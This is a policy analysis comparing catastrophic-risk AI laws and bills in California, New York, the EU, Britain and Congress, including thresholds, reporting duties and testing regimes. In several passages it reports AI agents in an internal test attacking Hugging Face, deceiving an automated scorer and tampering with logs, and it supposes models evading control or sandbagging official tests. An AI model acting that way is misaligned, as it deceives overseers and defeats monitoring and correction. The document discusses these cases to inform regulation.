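California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" for any of the following:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
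- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- conduct by an AI model, with limited human oversight, that does as much harm and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether ten deaths were enough. The last item could have covered dangers that nobody had named, but companies could not have known in advance exactly what it included.

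The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The smallest cluster of chips it would have regulated, which performs 10²⁰ operations a second, would need about 12 days at full speed to do 10²⁶ operations.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to promptly shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much besides training and testing, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

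The fines would have depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

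Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later is open to the same objection because it keeps the 10²⁶ threshold.

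### SB 53, the law California passed instead

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on frontier AI safety.

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster above a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

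- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, because such information gives them no added ability to cause harm. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

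Most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with revenues of more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

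Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers must not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who warn the authorities about a serious danger.

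Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid companies to release dangerous models. The framework must describe how the company decides whether to release a model, but the company chooses its own thresholds. It can therefore obey the law by meeting a lax standard, but risks a fine if it sets a strict one and misses it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

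The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

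In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and then subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that he sued in November, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards had led to the attack. SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so the state can sue over an incident too small to count as a catastrophe.

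### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

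The bill would have banned a company from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after she and the legislature agreed to change it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

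The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous deployments and the rule on distillation, so a company could cheaply copy much of a stronger model's ability without being covered by the law, as long as its own training used no more than 10²⁶ operations. They also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, which the final act omits.

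New York is still stricter than California in some ways. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. The office can write its own rules and may ask for more information than the act requires. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

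New York's decision to copy California supports Ziosi's (2026) view, in *Trust but Verify*, that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere. It also means any mistake in California's definition is now in two laws, though Congress could override both.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which accompanies *Article 51*, covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These risks must be able to spread widely and must significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

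The act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, and it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, whereas in California a state department can only recommend a new one to the legislature.

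The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among systemic risks. A recital helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties. Under *Article 55*, companies must evaluate models that pose systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the act, which they must obey whether or not they sign the code. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests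 Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or ask it to withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

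The European Commission does not seem eager to use these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when those are not enough. Soares reported in July that the office responsible had 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

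### The thresholds side by side

| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Training operations | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Political destabilisation | Loss of control | Unforeseen risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Over 10²⁶, costing over $100 million | Yes | Yes, on critical infrastructure | Doubtful | If the conduct would be a crime | Possibly, as "other grave harms" |
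| SB 53 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ | Yes | If the AI acts without meaningful oversight | No | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people | At least $1 billion | Over 10²⁶, costing over $100 million | Yes | If the AI acts alone and commits a crime | No | If the conduct would be a crime | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Over 10²⁶ | Yes | If the AI acts without meaningful oversight | No | Yes | No |
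| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | Over 10²⁵ (presumption) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, because its list of risks is open |

All five texts cover weapons, the danger on which politicians disagree least. The two American laws in force or about to take effect define catastrophic risk as foreseeable, which excludes risks no one could foresee. Some of their rules could still help with such risks. For example, a company reporting that a model deceived its developer does not need to know what disaster the deception might have led to.

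### A cyberattack that costs billions and kills nobody

Suppose a cyberattack on American banks does $3 billion of damage but kills nobody. Because banks are critical infrastructure, SB 1047 would have covered the attack if a model had carried it out or given precise instructions for it. The EU act would cover a similar attack in Europe, and regulators would not have to add up the cost first.

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whether an attack counts as a catastrophic risk depends on how closely people supervised the AI. An attack by AI agents acting alone would count, but one in which criminals directed each step would not. Many real cases would fall in between, such as the 2025 espionage campaign in which people left most of the work to Claude. Lawyers could dispute whether the people in that campaign exercised meaningful oversight.

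Whether a loss counts also depends on its type. The state laws count damage to property, including intangible property, but much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost business, which a court might not treat as property. The first version of New York's law referred to "rights in money or property", which is probably broader.

This result is hard to defend, and SB 1047 handled the case better. The bank loses the same amount whether or not a person was supervising the AI, and the developer may have been equally careless in both cases. Hacking laws already punish human attackers, but they don't make AI companies test their models for hacking ability.

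### An attack that kills 40

California's threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined. If a terrorist group used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 40 people, the attack would count as long as at least 11 others were seriously hurt. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo severely injured about 50 people in addition to those it killed, so it would probably have passed California's threshold, but not the threshold of 100 in the first version of New York's law.

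An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured nobody else would not count in either state. Nor would three separate attacks that killed 20 people each, because the casualties must come from a single incident. All of these might have counted as mass casualties under SB 1047. In the EU, a single death can make an incident serious, so a company would have to report such an attack.

The exact figure matters little when a company plans its safeguards. If a model could help someone kill 40 people with a nerve agent, it usually also poses a foreseeable risk of helping them kill 60, and the company has to deal with that risk beforehand.

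The figure matters more after an incident, when the company decides whether to report it. California requires companies to report harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A company might argue that 40 deaths are not a catastrophe. The attorney general might reply that the risk was of a much larger attack and that any harm from it counts. But a company must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It would make more sense to treat weapons the same way, with a high threshold for the risks companies must plan for and a much lower one for the incidents they must report.

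### Slow manipulation of an election

The American laws would not treat a chatbot that gradually turned voters towards one candidate as a catastrophic risk, because it would cause no deaths or property damage and involve no single incident. The chatbot would also do none of the three things SB 53 lists. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms covered threats to "public safety and security", but a court would probably not have applied it to persuasion.

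The EU act does cover this case, through its references to society and democratic processes and through the code's category of harmful manipulation. Proving such a case would be difficult. Even with a controlled experiment, Velez and colleagues could not show that hidden persuasion affected a hypothetical vote, and a regulator looking at a real election would have no control group.

Leaving out ordinary persuasion is reasonable because the next election can undo its effects, but it is less reasonable to leave out a group that uses AI to end free elections. A coup in which AI killed more than 50 people might count, but only if the AI acted without meaningful oversight or escaped control, and plotters would want to keep it under their control. California and New York also exclude lawful federal activity, so a president who used AI to take power by technically lawful steps would fall outside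 both definitions.

### Harm from a model used only inside the company

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its release, so it includes models used only inside a company. A large company's framework must also explain how it manages the risk of internally used models getting around oversight. Covering internal use is one of the law's main strengths, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

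The attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test, exposed a gap in the reporting rules. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Another ground for reporting might have applied. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such deception. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and tampered with logs during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking. The dispute would then be whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law gives no way to measure.

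SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would probably have required a company to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower one. He seems to be right about this, because a near miss is most useful to regulators before anyone has died, and requiring a report puts little burden on a company.

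The EU act may have a larger gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A company that kept its strongest model for its own use could argue that the act never applied to it. Soares called the Hugging Face attack an example of the type of risk the act was designed to address, but OpenAI did not plan to release the research models involved. The Commission does require companies to notify it while they are still developing an advanced model, which helps with models they intend to sell.

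### Britain's proposal for an international agreement

Britain has no law of this kind. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An agreement could cover countries that neither California nor the EU can regulate, including China. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each country would still need its own law to make companies comply.

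## Bills before Congress: who would test models and who could stop them

California and New York let AI companies choose their own safety thresholds, but most federal bills on catastrophic risk would give the government, or testers it licenses, more say over whether a company can release a dangerous model. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills on catastrophic risk rely on a few mechanisms, several of which senators had proposed by 2024.

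### Two early frameworks

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for licensing AI companies. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. People harmed by a model could also sue. The framework covered present harms as well as catastrophes, so a company might have needed a licence even if its model could not help anyone make a weapon.

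In April 2024, Romney proposed a narrower framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in one of those fields. Developers would have to notify the government before training such a model and get a licence before releasing it. They might be allowed to publish a low-risk model openly but have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were.

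The short list of dangers made clear what testers had to check. But it left out loss of control, so a model that deceived its developer could have received a licence if it did not help with any of the four kinds of attack.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The programme would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a new act.

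Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. The department would run classified tests, including attacks as sophisticated as those a capable enemy might use. Anyone who refused to take part, or who released a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill covers more dangers than any state law. The department would look for signs of weapons use by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception, loss of control, and a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Some definitions are too broad to be very useful. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover trivial errors such as a chatbot writing four paragraphs when its user asked for three.

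The main weakness of S. 2938 is that a company could release a model that did badly in testing, as long as it had taken part in the programme. The bill's sponsors wanted the tests to give Congress evidence for a later law. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and it would develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no clause on state laws, so it would probably leave most of California's and New York's rules in place.

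### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, according to the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace*.

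The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for casualties and damage, but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. If a model helped criminals build a hacking tool that could do billions of dollars in property damage, the risk would count as catastrophic even if people directed every step of the attack. California's definition would probably exclude that case.

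The bill would also make companies report any loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if no one was hurt. It does not define loss of control in this context, but the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

A company's duties depend on its size, measured over the previous three years:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
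- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they do.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private tester that the Commerce Department has licensed. It judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, at least once every six months.

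A company must meet both conditions, so one that had spent $20 billion but not yet sold anything would have only the lightest duties, even if it was close to building superintelligence. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for size and training computation but not lower them. That is a mistake, because better training methods may make smaller models dangerous.

The private testers would accept a company's safeguards if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the benefits, so the model would pass. Many people would not accept a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster from a single product, especially if the company's customers got the benefits and other people bore the risk.

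A company would have to respond to a bad assessment, but would not have to follow the tester's advice. To stop a model, the commerce secretary would need to issue an emergency order on the grounds that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could suspend the model's development, internal use and release, and would normally extend to later models trained largely on that model's output. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum penalty for most other violations would be $1 million a day.

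The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Almost any risk is present in the sense that the chance of disaster already exists, so the secretary could claim very wide power. A company would reply that "imminent" must mean the disaster is close. Courts could not settle the dispute until the secretary made a temporary order final, though they could hear constitutional claims earlier.

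These orders would also become the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised bans, but the government could not fall back on other powers if the procedure proved too slow.

The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Those subjects make up most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, protect children and regulate how people use AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the earlier discussion draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER would let states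 keep stronger laws.

### Emergency shutdowns and a ban

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, is mainly about stopping a model once something has gone wrong. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down completely.

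FRONTIER would give a similar power to the Commerce Department. Homeland Security has more experience with emergencies and cyberattacks, but Commerce has CAISI, whose staff evaluate models and would more easily judge the evidence. However, Commerce also exists to promote American business, so it might hesitate to shut down a leading company's main product.

Warner, who sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, puts more weight on government testing before release.

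Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett reported. The other bills would let a company build a more capable model if it could make the model safe enough, but this ban would apply regardless of how well a model did on safety tests.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September he had called for a law putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

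House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

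In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared both with the revised FRONTIER Act and judged SAFE the strongest. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What a company needs before release | Who could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
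|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (2025) | Energy Department | To have taken part in the tests, whatever the result | Nobody, if the company has taken part | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | Private testers licensed by the Commerce Department | A published report on the model | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER, revised | Private testers | No binding federal safety standard | The federal government | Allowed |
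| MONITOR | Private testers | Government approval | The federal government, by refusing approval | Allowed |
| SAFE (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | To meet government safety standards | Commerce secretary | Allowed |

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have been able to recover its losses from OpenAI without relying on state law or hacking statutes.

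Two other drafts combine these mechanisms differently. Senate negotiators were working on one that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Hashim considered much weaker than FRONTIER (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

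### Licensing or disclosure

The choice between licensing and disclosure matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model would give terrorists serious help. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, they can withhold approval until the company gives them better evidence. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company can release the model unless the commerce secretary issues an order. If the company asks for a hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

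Supporters of licensing think a company should have to prove that its model is safe, because it knows the model best and profits from releasing it. The United States requires the same of drug companies. But drug regulators have an accepted method, the clinical trial, and AI testers have nothing as reliable. If nobody can show that a model is safe, a strict regulator might approve nothing, and a lenient one might approve everything and give the public false confidence.

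Licensing also gives the government power it could abuse. An administration might delay approval for a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the president and blame the delay on safety. Emergency orders could be abused too, but the July version of FRONTIER would make the secretary state the basis for each order and send a copy to Congress within three days. A slow or silent refusal to approve a model is harder to challenge, so a licensing law would need deadlines and a right of appeal.

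Disclosure is cheaper than licensing, and it helps customers, journalists and state officials as well as the regulator. It works best when what a company has to publish would embarrass it. But a company that believes its rivals are about to overtake it may publish an alarming report and release the model anyway. The case for licensing is stronger for the gravest dangers, because nobody can recall a pathogen or published model weights.

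### Government or private testers

Supporters of private testing argue that the technology moves too fast for officials to keep up with. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said FRONTIER should create "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could encourage testers to develop better methods, and private firms can pay staff more than government agencies can.

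The July text provides little of the accountability Freedman wants. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed tester had assessed it, people could sue the tester only over a death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. A careless tester would mainly risk losing its licence.

Private testers would also depend on the companies they assess. FRONTIER has rules against conflicts of interest, but a very large developer would still choose its tester and pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The pressure to please clients could be worse in AI because there are so few of them, and a tester with only one would lose all its income from this work if that client left.

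The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar blueprint, pointed out that government testing could be faster and more independent, with only about five leading companies to cover. Government testers could also use secret information about weapons that officials would be reluctant to share with a private firm.

But the institute warned that a requirement to pass a test is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry out the tests. If five companies each released six models a year and a thorough test took one team six weeks, the tests would take 180 weeks of work, and CAISI would need at least four full-time teams. With only two, it would have to rush the tests or make companies wait.

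NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that audits and data-sharing in the discussion draft behind FRONTIER could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Protecting company secrets also matters for safety. If the Energy Department held copies of every leading company's weights, as S. 2938 would allow, a spy who broke into one government system could steal them all. SAFE's plan to put government evaluators inside the companies reduces that risk because the models could stay on site. The evaluators might grow too friendly with company staff, but the government could rotate them between companies.

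### Limiting the pace of progress

Most of these bills would have models assessed one at a time. That may not be enough if AI systems automate AI research, because each model could pass its tests even if successive models were improving faster than people could learn to control them.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the first bill to deal with this directly. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

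A limit on inputs, such as computing power, is easier to check. Kokotajlo, for example, proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research. But progress also comes from better methods. If a company could increase its training computation by only 50% a year while its methods became twice as efficient, its effective computation would still triple. AI systems that were good at research might find such improvements much faster, which is the situation the limit is meant to control.

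A limit on capabilities is closer to what matters, but much harder to apply. Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained, and a company could appear to comply by training the model to do badly on the official tests. Regulators would also have to decide which abilities to count, because a limit on average test scores could hold back medical research while allowing a dangerous jump in hacking ability.

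Requiring human oversight looks more practical for now. An inspector could check whether people had approved each major training run and could explain the important changes, although under a badly written rule an employee could comply by approving everything. CAISI could start with this requirement and collect the data it needs to set numerical limits later.

### One failed test under three bills

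Suppose a very large company has trained a model with three times the 10²⁶ operations needed for coverage. In a trial, chemistry graduates who use the model produce workable plans for a nerve agent far more often than graduates who have only the internet. The company believes its filters will block such requests from the public and wants to release the model in a month.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department tests the model and sends the company a report describing the danger and ways to reduce it. Because the company has cooperated, it can release the model on schedule and unchanged. The department can tell Congress what it found and recommend a stricter law. It might try to delay the release by arguing that the company has not finished participating, but the bill does not specify when participation ends.

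Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company's private tester must decide whether the filters are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh the risk. If they are not, the tester recommends changes. The company has 14 days to reply, and the tester has another seven to comment on the reply. The company can release the model in the meantime unless its own published framework rules that out.

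If the tester considers the risk imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a temporary order lasting at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts another 90 days, so the secretary could block the model for about four and a half months before needing a new finding based on the latest facts.

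Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the company and would find the problem before the company used the model, even internally. If the model did not meet the government's standards, the company would have to improve it, for example by training it on less chemistry or restricting it to vetted users. If the model still seemed too dangerous, the commerce secretary could block its release.

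SAFE gives the best protection in this case, but only once it is fully in force. Most of its rules would begin 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once. If the president signed it in March 2027, the routine tests might not be compulsory until September 2028. The July version of FRONTIER would also take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for private testers, and companies would then have a year to comply from the day it licensed the first available tester. A shorter delay for weapons tests would make sense, since several companies already run them.

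### Could a law define superintelligence?

A ban on superintelligence needs a definition that companies can apply before they break the law. The White House has made the word less clear by using "Super Intelligence" for AI in general since September 2026. U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 uses it for a particular kind of AI, which must have, or be easy to modify to have, all of these characteristics:

1. It can work on its own for "long stretches of time" towards broad objectives.
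2. It can match or exceed human performance across "most domains or tasks".
3. It can "potentially" improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

OpenAI's agents arguably had the first of these in July 2026, when they kept up an attack for days. The third is worded so loosely that a regulator could apply it to almost any model that is good at programming and has once evaded its developer's controls. In practice, the result would depend largely on the second.

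Suppose a regulator lists 100 mental tasks. A model beats the best people at 40, matches an average adult at another 20 and does worse than almost everyone at the other 40. If "human performance" means that of an average adult, the model passes 60 tasks and counts as superintelligent. If it means that of the best people in each field, the model passes only 40 and does not. The regulator could also change the result by splitting mathematics into ten tasks or combining it into one.

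This vagueness does little harm in S. 2938, where the definition only guides the department's advice to Congress, but in a ban the definition would decide whether a company had committed an offence. Testing a finished model would also be too late if the danger was that the model would escape during training, so the law would have to rely on a prediction of whether it would.

A workable ban would probably have to prohibit something easier to observe, such as training runs above a certain size or AI systems that design their successors without human approval. Both are imperfect substitutes. A superintelligence might need less computation than the limit allowed, for example, and a harmless system might need more. But a company could tell in advance whether it was about to break such a rule, and an inspector could check.

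## Should catastrophic risks or present harms come first?

Many critics of the extinction warnings think Congress should deal first with the harm AI already does. Some also argue that talk of extinction makes this harm worse by distracting legislators from it. Senators heard this argument, and the case against it, at a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023.

### The doomsday forum

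Schumer, then the majority leader, hosted the forum with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. It was the eighth of nine such meetings on AI. Senator Schumer's office, in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, lists 15 guests who filed statements:

- **Companies and investors:** Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Madry (OpenAI), Robert Playter (Boston Dynamics), Vijay Balasubramaniyan (Pindrop), Rocco Casagrande (Gryphon Scientific), Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz) and Andrew Ng (AI Fund)
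- **Universities:** Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Renée Cummings and Alexander Titus
- **Research and advocacy groups:** Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Hodan Omaar (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), Janet Haven (Data & Society) and Okezue Bell (Fidutam)

An advance list from Axios (2023) also included Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, but the official list has no statement from her or any other union representative.

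The guests disagreed over whether AI as capable as people was an existential threat and whether it would arrive soon, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Those who thought the senators were hearing too much about doomsday had different reasons for concern. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, feared that "AI Doomerism" would lead to misguided regulation and hold back useful technology. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, feared that talk of doomsday would distract Congress from passing the laws people needed. She listed harm to workers, racial bias in medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. Bourgon disagreed with both, arguing that the coming systems were different and that Congress could not reuse the regulatory approach of the past fifty years.

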